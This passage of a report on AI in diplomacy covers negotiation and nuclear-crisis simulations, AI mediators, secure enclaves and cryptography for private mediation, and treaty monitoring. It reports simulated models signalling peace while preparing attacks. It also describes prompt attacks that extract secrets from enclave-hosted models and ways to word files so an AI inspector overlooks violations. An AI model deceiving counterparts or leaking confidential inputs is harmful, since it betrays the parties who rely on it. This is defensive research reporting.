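The most elaborate agent also improved with practice. Over 20 runs its index rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version with no memory between runs reached only 65.2. The same team designed both the test and the winning agent, which may have favoured that agent, and they say the game is not a model of real diplomacy. States meet the same partners year after year, so learning from earlier deals should help them, even though they can't replay a trade dispute 20 times. But having that information may not be enough. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*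 (2026) introduces the term "trust–agreement gap" for the value that agents leave unused even when past talks have taught them whom to trust.

### Simulated crises

None of these experiments involved threats of force. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises, playing against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

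No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. They sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and their threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Deadlines greatly changed their behaviour. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75 percent of those with one. Claude won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. Real summits have deadlines too, so an AI delegate that seemed cautious in rehearsals might behave quite differently as a deadline approaches.

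The game's design probably encouraged some of this. Every game ended with a winner, and 86 percent ended in a knockout, so the models were competing to win rather than looking for terms both sides could accept.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked simpler questions far more often. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, including 25 about arms control. They varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Models gave the same answer to a prompt all five times in only 43 percent of cases.

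Some inconsistency is expected because the researchers shuffled the answers and left the models' normal randomness switched on. But officials who ask a model once would not know whether it would give the same answer again. Asking five times takes little effort and would at least show them when the advice is unstable.

The arms-control results are a little more encouraging for anyone choosing a model as a delegate, because the models differed less. Of the 28 pairs of models, 10 differed significantly on whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement, compared with 27 on how to handle escalation. That may be partly because there were fewer arms-control scenarios and only two possible answers, which makes differences harder to detect.

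An earlier CSIS test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven older models 400 scenarios. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to recommend escalation, while Claude, GPT, Mistral and the larger version of Llama tended to recommend reducing the conflict. In both CSIS tests, the advice also depended on which country was asking, which matters if rivals are to share a system.

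Simulations like these can show what models tend to do by default and how easily a deadline or a change of wording alters it, but not how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, where it would have different instructions and officials would argue over its advice. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how anyone uses these systems. A foreign ministry would learn more from rehearsing its next negotiation with the delegate and instructions it intends to use.

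### Mediators

Some weaknesses of AI delegates matter less in a mediator, which doesn't have to outwit anyone. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which helps a small group write a joint statement on a political question. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion.

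1. Each member privately writes down an opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the most promising drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts and write critiques of the winner.
6. The language model uses the critiques to write revised drafts, which go through the same selection, and the members choose the final statement.

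The predicted rankings let the system try many drafts without making people read them all. In the 2024 experiments, participants in Britain preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The margin is modest, especially since the human mediators were ordinary participants and not professionals. Endorsing a statement is also easier than accepting a smaller quota, because it doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

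*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested AI mediation in bargaining between pairs of people, who negotiated the sale of a fictional web domain. Half of the pairs kept whatever deal they reached. For the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence after the deal and proposed an improved version, which took effect only if both sides accepted it. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa suggested this procedure in 1985 and called it post-settlement settlement.

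Negotiators can more safely reveal their needs after they reach a deal, since at worst they keep that deal. While the price is undecided, a buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch will hide her deadline, because the seller could use it to charge more. Once they have fixed the price, she can tell the mediator about the deadline, and the seller may admit that he also wants a quick sale.

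Both sides accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The AI kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 and mostly added terms that people had forgotten to settle, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Participants with a mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without one.

Older software for the same purpose did much worse. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. However, the comparison is tilted in the language model's favor. The older software judged improvements by preferences the parties had stated in advance, whereas Yang and Nyarko counted how often people accepted a proposal, with at most a $3 bonus at stake and no domain to transfer. Some of the extra satisfaction may also come from the attention of a friendly interviewer, since the other pairs had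 no interview.

Using this procedure to improve treaties they already have would be a low-risk way for governments to start. It wouldn't help states that can't reach a first agreement, such as the mackerel parties. States also negotiate with each other repeatedly. If Norway tells a mediator after this year's talks that it would have settled for less, that won't harm this year's deal but would be very damaging in next year's talks. Running the mediator on secure hardware might prevent leaks, but it wouldn't stop the parties from lying to it.

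### Trials with working diplomats

ComplexChaos, a Silicon Valley start-up, tried its AI tool with climate negotiators from nine African countries in Bonn in July 2025. As the negotiators prepared, the tool interviewed them, suggested perspectives they had overlooked, and combined their contributions. This could help small delegations, because climate talks can cover more than 120 agenda items in a few days and produce over 100,000 pages of material, far more than such a delegation can read. Afterward, 91 percent of participants said they had gained insights they would otherwise have missed. The company also reports a 60 percent cut in coordination time and a 35 percent rise in empathy.

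The heads of ComplexChaos published these figures themselves, in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*. The article attributes the figures to participants' feedback, but doesn't give the number of participants or mention a comparison group. People are not very good at judging how much time a new tool has saved them, and they tend to be polite about it to its builders. The negotiators were also preparing and looking for common ground, which is very different from bargaining with an opponent. The trial shows that working diplomats are willing to use such a tool, but it is weak evidence that the tool improves agreements.

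Harvard's Belfer Center is taking a broader approach with its MOVE 37 project, which aims to build tools for research, analysis, strategy and the talks themselves, such as software that tracks every country's position. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel where the team presented its plans. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, recalled negotiating a recommendation on AI ethics among 193 countries, which attracted 55,000 comments. She would have liked more help from AI in mapping countries' positions.

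The team had no measured results to present, but it plans to develop ways to evaluate the tools, which will be difficult. Charlie Posniak, one of the researchers, said that defining success when many parties want different things is an unsolved problem. In Project Deal, researchers could compare the prices of the same bicycle. To evaluate a tool used in treaty negotiations, they would have to know what the diplomats would have achieved without it, and they can't rerun the summit to find out.

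Everyone on the panel wanted humans to stay in charge, but that preference may lead to worse results. Yang and Nyarko mention a 2026 experiment by Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 people, in which participants preferred an AI adviser that left them in control to an AI delegate that negotiated for them, although the delegate got them better results. Diplomats have careers and national interests to protect, so they will probably have an even stronger preference for control.

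### Why a state is harder to represent than a buyer

A delegate buying for one person can make mistakes even when that person knows roughly what they want. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. A state's delegate has a harder job because the government's ministries disagree with each other, and the public they serve is even more divided. At the MOVE 37 panel, Slavina Ancheva asked the audience to imagine a negotiator who faces seven counterparts from seven political groups and has to answer to 27 countries.

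The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in 1988 as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each has to get the result past its own parliament, coalition partners, lobbies and voters. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that could win approval at home. A deal can last only if it lies in the win-sets of both sides.

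Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing a fishing quota. A's government would accept any share of at least 45 percent, and B's government would let A have up to 60 percent, so the two governments could agree on anything in between. If A's parliament will ratify nothing below 55 percent, the range shrinks to between 55 and 60. If B's parliament also refuses to let A have more than 50 percent, no split can pass both parliaments.

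Putnam noticed that a small win-set can be an advantage in negotiations. When only A's parliament is stubborn, A's negotiator can truthfully say that parliament will reject anything below 55 percent, and B has to give way or go without a deal. Every government therefore has a reason to exaggerate its troubles at home, and its delegate would have to decide how far to believe other governments' claims of such troubles.

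Governments also misjudge their own parliaments. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government intends to keep its word but can't get the votes. Other states therefore have to worry about a government's political strength at home as well as its honesty.

An AI delegate could compare each draft of a treaty with everything legislators have said on the subject and warn its government early about the clauses most likely to prevent ratification. A system like the Habermas Machine could help ministries settle on a common position before talks begin. But politicians change their minds once a treaty is in the news, and some decide how to vote only after seeing what they can get in return.

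Speed makes the problem worse. If a state's delegate settled 100 issues with every other member of the United Nations, it would return with 19,200 agreed items. The state's parliament could not debate them one by one, so it would have to approve them in bulk or give the delegate a detailed mandate in advance. If it chose a mandate, the political fight would be over the mandate's terms. A mandate precise enough to guide the delegate would also contain the information other governments most want.

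## Can states let a machine read their secrets?

Governments could bargain more easily if a machine read both sides' negotiating mandates and other confidential files, returned a single answer of a kind they had agreed on in advance, and deleted everything else. Japan had no such intermediary before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, so it had no safe way to show Russia how strong it was.

Some chips can already run a language model on secret data at almost normal speed. States that use them have to trust the company that made the chip and whoever has custody of the machine. Cryptography can replace most of this trust, but using it to combine two governments' secrets is practical only for much simpler calculations.

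### A mediator that forgets

The usual proposal puts a language model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. For the mackerel talks, it would work like this:

1. The governments agree on a model, its instructions and the answers it may give, and their experts read all the code.
2. The operator loads the program into the enclave, and each government checks that it is the approved version.
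3. Each government encrypts its true position so that only the enclave can decrypt it. Norway might send the smallest share it would accept and what it would give for access to British waters.
4. The model reads all the positions and looks for terms that everyone could accept.
5. A filter lets through only "deal", with the terms, or "no deal".
6. The enclave erases the positions and the model's working notes.

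If the result is "no deal", the governments learn only that their positions did not overlap, so a failed attempt does little to weaken any of them in the next negotiation.

The check in step 2 relies on attestation, a cryptographic statement from a chip about which code it is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe how it works. A government sends the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip computes a hash of the code, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs both with a secret key held in the hardware:

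σ = Sign<sub>*sk*</sub>(Hash(code), nonce)

The government checks the signature against the corresponding public key and compares the hash with that of the code its experts read. The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an attestation from before it changed the program. Further signatures can cover the model, the inputs and the answer. In Duddu and He's tests, computing the model's hash took about a minute at the start, and the rest of the process added less than 0.2 percent to the running time.

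Attestation shows which program is running, but the approved program can still leak secrets. Duddu and He ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip and gave them documents containing sensitive details. When an attacker wrote questions to extract these details, the unprotected models revealed them in 49 to 100 percent of cases. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check every answer and rewrite suspicious ones. These defenses cut leaks under attack to 4 percent or less, but raised the time per question from 2 or 3 seconds to between 10 and 12, or to about 40 when an answer needed rewriting.

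Even a 4 percent chance of a leak is too high if a rival can keep asking. Over 50 independent questions, the chance of at least one leak would be 87 percent. A mediator that can answer only "deal" or "no deal" leaks much less, but it still leaks something. Suppose Iceland's secret minimum is a 12 percent share. Norway could submit a series of false positions and watch where the answer changes. If each run halves the remaining range, seven runs are enough to find Iceland's minimum to the nearest percentage point. The governments would therefore have to limit the number of runs or penalize backing out of a "deal".

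In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue that a capable language model could act as a trusted third party for problems that cryptography cannot handle. Cryptographic methods need an exact formula, and nobody can write one to determine whether an offer on port access meets another country's worries about its coastal towns. The model would have to retain nothing it reads, share information only through fixed channels, and be good at the task. Shumailov and colleagues concede that the guarantees would be weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proofs.

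Deletion is one of the weak points. ARIA wants to develop "verifiable forgetting", in which a recipient can prove that it has deleted data by an agreed time, but no proof can rule out that somebody copied the data earlier. Governments can check that the approved program had no way to write data outside the enclave, and that the memory it used has lost power. Shumailov and colleagues noted in January 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in mechanism to ensure that nothing remained after a session, so operators had to use measures such as switching the machine off and on again.

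Economists have studied a commercial version of the same problem. An inventor has to show an idea to an investor to get paid, but the investor can then use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that both sides send AI agents into an enclave. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) summarises the procedure. The agents inspect the invention and negotiate a price. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention and the payment commitment together. Otherwise, the investor learns nothing. According to *NDAI Agreements*, this works even if the agents make moderate mistakes, because the investor can cap its budget and the inventor can set a minimum price.

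However, the enclave fully protects only inventions worth less than a certain amount, because an attacker will spend more on breaking it when the secret is worth more. Above that threshold, the inventor does better to reveal only part of the invention. War plans are worth more than most inventions, so a government would probably show the machine only some of what it knows.

### An AI inspector

The same hardware could run the AI auditor that Forethought proposes, which examines one party's files on behalf of another. Shumailov and colleagues describe a very simple version for a regulator and a company. The two agree on a model and an instruction, such as to answer "YES" only if the company stores users' private data dangerously. The model can read the company's code and database but can't change anything, and it can output only "YES" or "NO". Between states, such an auditor might check whether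 a ministry's fish landing records match the catch it reported.

A one-word answer limits what the inspector can leak, but also what it can explain. A government that received only a "YES" would want to know the reason, and giving the reason would reveal part of the files. One solution would be to agree beforehand that human inspectors will check a particular record after a "YES".

The questions may be as sensitive as the files, since they can reveal what the asking state's spies already know. In one of Duddu and He's applications, the party asking can hide its question from the document's owner. But then the owner can't check that the treaty allows the question, so the agreed program would have to reject any question it doesn't allow.

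Attestation also creates a conflict. It means little unless both governments can examine the model, so in practice they need one that is open to both. But anyone who has a model can rehearse attacks on it in private, as Shumailov and colleagues warn. A government expecting an inspection could spend months finding out which wording in its files makes the model overlook a violation, much as a contestant in the MIT negotiation competition hacked opposing agents. (Whether the model favours one side even without such tricks is a separate question.)

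Finally, the inspector sees only what the owner gives it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, designed for testing secret AI models. The developer first gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its model. The auditor chooses the tests only afterwards, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. The developer then proves how the model scored without revealing the model. States could do the same with records by exchanging fingerprints of their catch databases every month and choosing the questions later. This would stop a government from rewriting its records before an inspection, but not from entering false figures to begin with.

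### Cryptography instead of trusted chips

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something together while each keeps its own data secret. Suppose Norway, Iceland and the EU want to know their total planned catch. Norway splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Iceland and the EU do the same. Each party adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total catch, and no party has sent its own figure to another.

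Addition is easy, but multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. It also uses functions that are not simple sums or products, and these are often the most demanding part. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use multi-party computation, encrypted computation or both. The largest conventional model that researchers had run with full protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024. It has not grown since, although public models have passed a trillion parameters.

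Das and colleagues project that a model with 70 billion parameters would need between two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. Even at the fastest projected speed, a mediator would take about 32 hours to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A more serious problem for diplomacy is that 55 of the 62 systems assume that all participants follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from the messages. Rival states would have to plan for participants who actively cheat, but only four of the systems defend against them.

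Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on another's encrypted data without decrypting it. Only the holder of the key can read the result. If the data came from two rival governments, neither could safely hold the whole key, so they would have to split it between them. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt using eight H100 chips. Processing the prompt's 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, took 25.3 seconds, not including the time to write a response.

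A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It suits an inspector much better than a mediator. A state could run the agreed model on its own files, in its own building, and prove to the other side that it reported the result correctly. To do this, it commits to the numbers in the calculation and then answers random challenges, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The proof can't replace a mediator that combines the secrets of two rivals, because the party that produces it has to see all the data.

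These proofs are getting faster. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list an early system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token, partly because it uses a better chip, although it does not yet hide the data. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a system called FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as a model normally takes to read the prompt. If reading takes ten seconds, the proof takes 12 to 16 minutes, which an arms inspector could easily wait for. Xia and colleagues also list a company, Attestable, that reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, a speed at which proofs would hardly delay an inspection.

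Another way to save time is to prove only a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one such run on a model with 70 billion parameters. Song's system also uses samples, and at its default settings a cheat could alter just under half of the computation without being caught. Song also does not promise to catch small changes to the output. The system may be good enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it might miss a state that removes a single "not" from an inspection report.

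| Tool | What states must trust | Slowdown on large models | Largest task shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The chip's maker, the program and whoever has custody of the machine | Under 7%, in benchmarks that Duddu and He cite | Models of 7–9 billion parameters in their tests, though the hardware can run larger ones |
| Multi-party computation | The mathematics and, in most systems, that participants follow the rules | 1,000- to 100,000-fold | A 13-billion-parameter model |
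| Computation on encrypted data | The mathematics and whoever holds the key | About 10,000-fold | An 8-billion-parameter model reading 128 tokens |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics (the prover still sees all the data) | 71- to 93-fold for FlashProve | Full proofs for a model well above 30 billion parameters, and one sampled run at 70 billion |

Cryptography is much faster when the question is simple. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing their wealth, and computers now solve this problem easily. States could each run their own language model privately and use cryptography only to compare the answers. In the mackerel dispute, each government's delegate could go through 1,000 possible packages and mark the ones it would accept. Multi-party computation would then find a package that all seven parties had marked,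 which takes only about 6,000 yes-or-no operations. No machine would have to read more than one government's secrets, but there would also be no mediator to suggest packages that weren't on the list.

This division of labour fits ARIA's advice to use secure hardware where little is at stake, and cryptography for important matters where the calculation is small or the parties can tolerate long delays.

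### When the host is a state

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken commercial enclaves, and the manufacturers do not promise to prevent this. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's description of the H100's protection excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks".

Businesses can often accept this, because a cloud company that opened its customers' machines would risk lawsuits and lose their trust. A government that hosts the mediator has far more to gain from the secrets inside. It has national laboratories, it can keep the machine for as long as it likes, and no court can punish it. It might also force a chipmaker on its territory to hand over the signing keys. It could then build a fake enclave that produces valid attestations, and the victim might not find out for years. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have particular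 reason to worry about this.

The two sides could instead guard the machine together in a neutral country. Shumailov and colleagues imagine going further, by having experts X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, and keeping it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The two sides could also divide each secret between two machines with chips from different countries, so that an attacker would have to break into both, but this would bring back much of the slowness of multi-party computation. Chips meant to report on a rival's AI data centres raise similar worries.

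### What nuclear inspectors tried

Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for decades. An inspector can measure an object's radiation to check that it is a real nuclear warhead, but the measurements would reveal how the warhead is built. The researchers' first approach was the information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurements and shows only a green or red light. British and Norwegian researchers built one that checked for weapons-grade plutonium.

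Both sides have to trust the same device. The host fears that it secretly records the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the light that shows the result. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser later built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple computers. Nobody in 1975 would have planted a backdoor for warhead inspections, and the chip has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, so experts can examine it thoroughly.

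In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret. It compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspectors fire neutrons through each object at a set of detectors, which the host has secretly preloaded with counts. If 300 neutrons would reach a certain detector behind a real warhead, the host preloads that detector with 700. When the object is genuine, this detector and all the others end at 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the object's shape.

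If a fake lets 450 neutrons through, the host might try to hide it by preloading 550. But after the host has loaded the detectors, the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind which object. If the set preloaded with 550 ends up behind the reference warhead, the total is 850 and the host is caught. A cheating host has a 50 percent chance of going undetected in one round and less than a one in a thousand chance of going undetected in all ten of ten rounds.

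A Princeton team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the idea in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes and detectors that contain no electronics. Researchers at MIT tested a different physical method on stand-ins for warheads in 2018. No treaty has used either method. Inspectors can use them to answer only one narrow question, and they need a reference warhead that they believe is real. Still, both methods avoid the deletion problem, because the inspector's equipment never holds a readable copy of the design. An AI mediator can't work this way, since it has to read the states' positions to find a deal.

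### A limit that secrecy cannot remove

Even a perfectly secure mediator would miss some good deals, because the parties have reason to lie to it. Suppose one state wants to buy fishing access from another. The access is worth *b* to the buyer and *s* to the seller. Each state knows only its own value, and both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A deal can benefit both whenever *b* is greater than *s*. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can secure all such deals if taking part is voluntary, nobody outside adds money and each side pursues its own interest. The theorem holds whenever the two ranges of possible values overlap. It is one of the impossibility results behind Forethought's admission that some parties will gain by misleading a mediator.

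The mediator could ask for both values and set the price halfway between them. If *b* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.4, honest answers would produce a deal at 0.5. But the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. In the standard solution to this game, the buyer reports 0.48 and the seller 0.52, so the mediator finds no deal.

To make honesty the best policy in every case, the mediator would have to give each side the entire gain. The buyer would pay 0.4 and the seller would receive 0.6, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 0.2. The shortfall would average 1/6, equal to the average gain from trade. Without outside money, the mediator has to give up some worthwhile deals so that a side that exaggerates risks losing the deal.

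The best possible mechanism trades only when *b* − *s* is at least 1/4. If *d* is the gap *b* − *s*, a positive gap of size *d* has a probability density of 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*). This is 1/6 for all worthwhile deals (*d* from 0 to 1) and 9/64 for the deals the mechanism makes (*d* from 1/4 to 1). The mechanism therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent. It misses seven out of every 16 worthwhile deals, all of them the ones with the smallest gains.

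Splitting the difference between two sealed offers already achieves this in the standard solution, so even a very capable AI mediator could do no better here. It could still help by finding terms nobody had thought of, which would make the gap larger.

The loss may also shrink when states negotiate over many issues at once. In 2007 the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that a mediator can limit how often each party claims to care strongly. If a state is likely to care strongly about 20 of 100 issues, it may make only 20 such claims. If it exaggerates over mackerel, it has one fewer claim to use on tariffs or port access. The loss approaches zero as the number of issues grows, and dealings over many years can have a similar effect.

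This requires the issues to be largely independent and the mediator to have a good idea of how often each state will feel strongly about an issue. States would also have to be willing to trade one issue against another, which two governments can't do if they are fighting over a single island and care about little else.

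## How much of what treaties regulate can be observed?

Each party to an agreement needs to know whether the others are keeping it. Satellites, seismometers and ship trackers record much of the large or long-lasting activity that states carry out in the open, but far less of what happens indoors or underground. So far, AI has mostly helped people get through data that sensors were already collecting, so it has changed what can be observed less than one might expect.

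How well sensors can monitor what a treaty regulates depends on how much of the relevant area they cover, how often they observe it, how small an event they can detect, and whether anyone can attribute the event to a particular state or company. A weakness in one can cancel out strength in the others. Suppose a gas well leaks for three hours, and a satellite sensitive enough to detect the leak passes over every two days. The chance that it passes during the leak is 3/48, or about 6 percent, and clouds could still block its view. If the well leaks all year, the satellite passes over more than 180 times during the leak.

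| What the treaty regulates | Area covered | Time between observations | Smallest detectable event | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | The whole world | None (stations record continuously) | About 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent | Usually clear from the location |
| Nuclear material | Declared sites in some 190 states | From continuous cameras to yearly visits | The goal is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Clear at declared sites |
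| Methane leaks | Over 3,800 sites under regular UN observation | About two days, if there are no clouds | 1 to 3 tonnes an hour for public satellites, 50 to 200 kg for specialised ones | The facility is usually clear, its owner less so |
| Fishing | Radar covers about 15 percent of the ocean, including most busy waters | Minutes for tracker signals, days for radar | Boats of roughly 25 metres, with many smaller ones missed | Clear if the tracker is on, otherwise only position and size |
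| Forest clearing | Most humid tropical forest | 6 to 12 days for radar | About 0.2 hectares | The place is clear, the culprit and the permit are not |
| Troops and ceasefires | Wherever someone points a satellite or posts a monitor | Hours to days | A single vehicle in the open | Good for large units, poor for single shots |

### Nuclear explosions

The most complete of these networks is the International Monitoring System, run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). Its stations detect ground tremors, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Tremors and sound show where an explosion happened and how large it was, and radioactive traces can show that it was nuclear. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the planned 321 stations had passed certification by the end of 2025.

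The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared. In a February statement, CTBTO (2026) put the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, said in April that it was "way less confident" about anything smaller, according to the news outlet Rudaw.

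That gap is at the centre of a dispute between the United States and China. In February 2026 the US government accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as about 2.75. In a second statement, CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small tremors at that time, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level. Floyd said that these data alone could not establish the cause. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, places the tremors well over 100 km from China's Lop Nur test site. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in satellite images of the site that would confirm or disprove the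 accusation.

The American explanation, according to the Indian news site ThePrint, is that China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. In a 1966 American experiment in a salt cavity in Mississippi, decoupling weakened the tremors about 70-fold. At that rate, an explosion of 5,000 tonnes would look like one of about 70 tonnes. PISM (2026), a Polish institute, also mentions innocent explanations, such as a large conventional explosion or the small experiments without a chain reaction that the treaty allows, although it infers that American analysts had high confidence in their sources.

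An on-site inspection might have settled the matter in 2020, but the treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force, and it still needs nine ratifications. An inspection could cover at most 1,000 square kilometres and extend no more than 50 km in any direction. The two positions that CTBTO published are about 59 km apart, so one inspection could not include both, though locations of such weak tremors are imprecise and both tremors may have come from the same place. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* describes a six-week trial inspection that CTBTO has scheduled for October and November 2026, the first on this scale since 2014.

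AI helps here by finding weak events in noisy data. The older software first identifies the signals each station has received, then looks for an event that would explain them. A newer program, NET-VISA, starts with a hypothetical event at a particular location and calculates how likely each station was to record it, counting a station's failure to detect the event as evidence too. Its developers, Arora, Russell and Sudderth, reported in 2013 that it missed about 60 percent fewer events than the software then in use. CTBTO's member states approved it as the starting point for human analysts only in 2025. Finding more small events does not make it easier to tell what caused them, however, and most of the additional ones will be earthquakes and mining blasts.

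The network also needs constant repair. Over 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025, and CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. Each host country must pay to run its own auxiliary seismic stations, and some developing countries struggle to do so.

### Methane

AI has made the clearest measured difference in the search for methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas wells, coal mines and landfills. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which searches satellite data for large leaks and notifies the government and the company concerned. According to UNEP, satellites first scan wide areas for high concentrations of methane, analysts then look for the source in sharper images, and AI models monitor the site from then on.

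*Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen et al., 2025) describes the model that MARS uses for images from the public satellites Sentinel-2 and Landsat. Methane absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so a plume slightly darkens the image at those wavelengths. The model compares each new image with a similar cloudless one from the previous three months, accounts for the wind, and estimates whether each pixel is part of a plume. At 697 sites that were not in its training data, the model found 78 percent of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the images without a plume. The standard method, which flags any sufficiently large difference between two images, found about as many plumes but wrongly flagged 69 percent of the images without a plume.

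The model saves analysts time. Without it, an analyst would have to look through 22 times as many images to find 500 plumes, and checking one can take five minutes. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say the model lets a team of five do work that would otherwise take dozens of people. Across all of MARS, which draws on more than 30 satellite instruments, analysts can process 12 to 15 times more data than before, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026).

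The 78 percent figure probably overstates the share of leaks the system detects. The researchers counted only plumes that experts had found in the images, so a leak too faint for the experts to see never counted as a miss. Releasing a known amount of gas is a better test. In such experiments, the model detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour, but only 5 of 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes.

Specialised satellites detect methane much better. In the largest experiment of this kind, researchers in Arizona timed 481 methane releases to coincide with passes by 11 satellites, and 15 teams analysed the images without knowing the answers. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports that the dedicated sensors found nearly all plumes on clear days. With few clouds and moderate wind, they reliably detected leaks of 50 to 200 kg an hour. But many of these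 satellites photograph only small areas chosen in advance, so they are better for checking suspected leaks than for searching a whole country.

MethaneSAT was meant to fill part of this gap. It could measure total methane emissions from an entire oil field, including thousands of leaks too small to notice individually. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American nonprofit, launched the $88 million satellite in 2024 and lost contact with it in June 2025. A treaty that relies on a single satellite can suddenly lose its source of new data in the same way. The data MethaneSAT had already sent showed higher emissions from oil and gas than expected, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. Such totals matter for treaties because countries report their own emissions, and *An audit from orbit* (The Salata Institute, 2026) describes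 satellite data suggesting that some of them miscount.

### Ships, forests and soldiers

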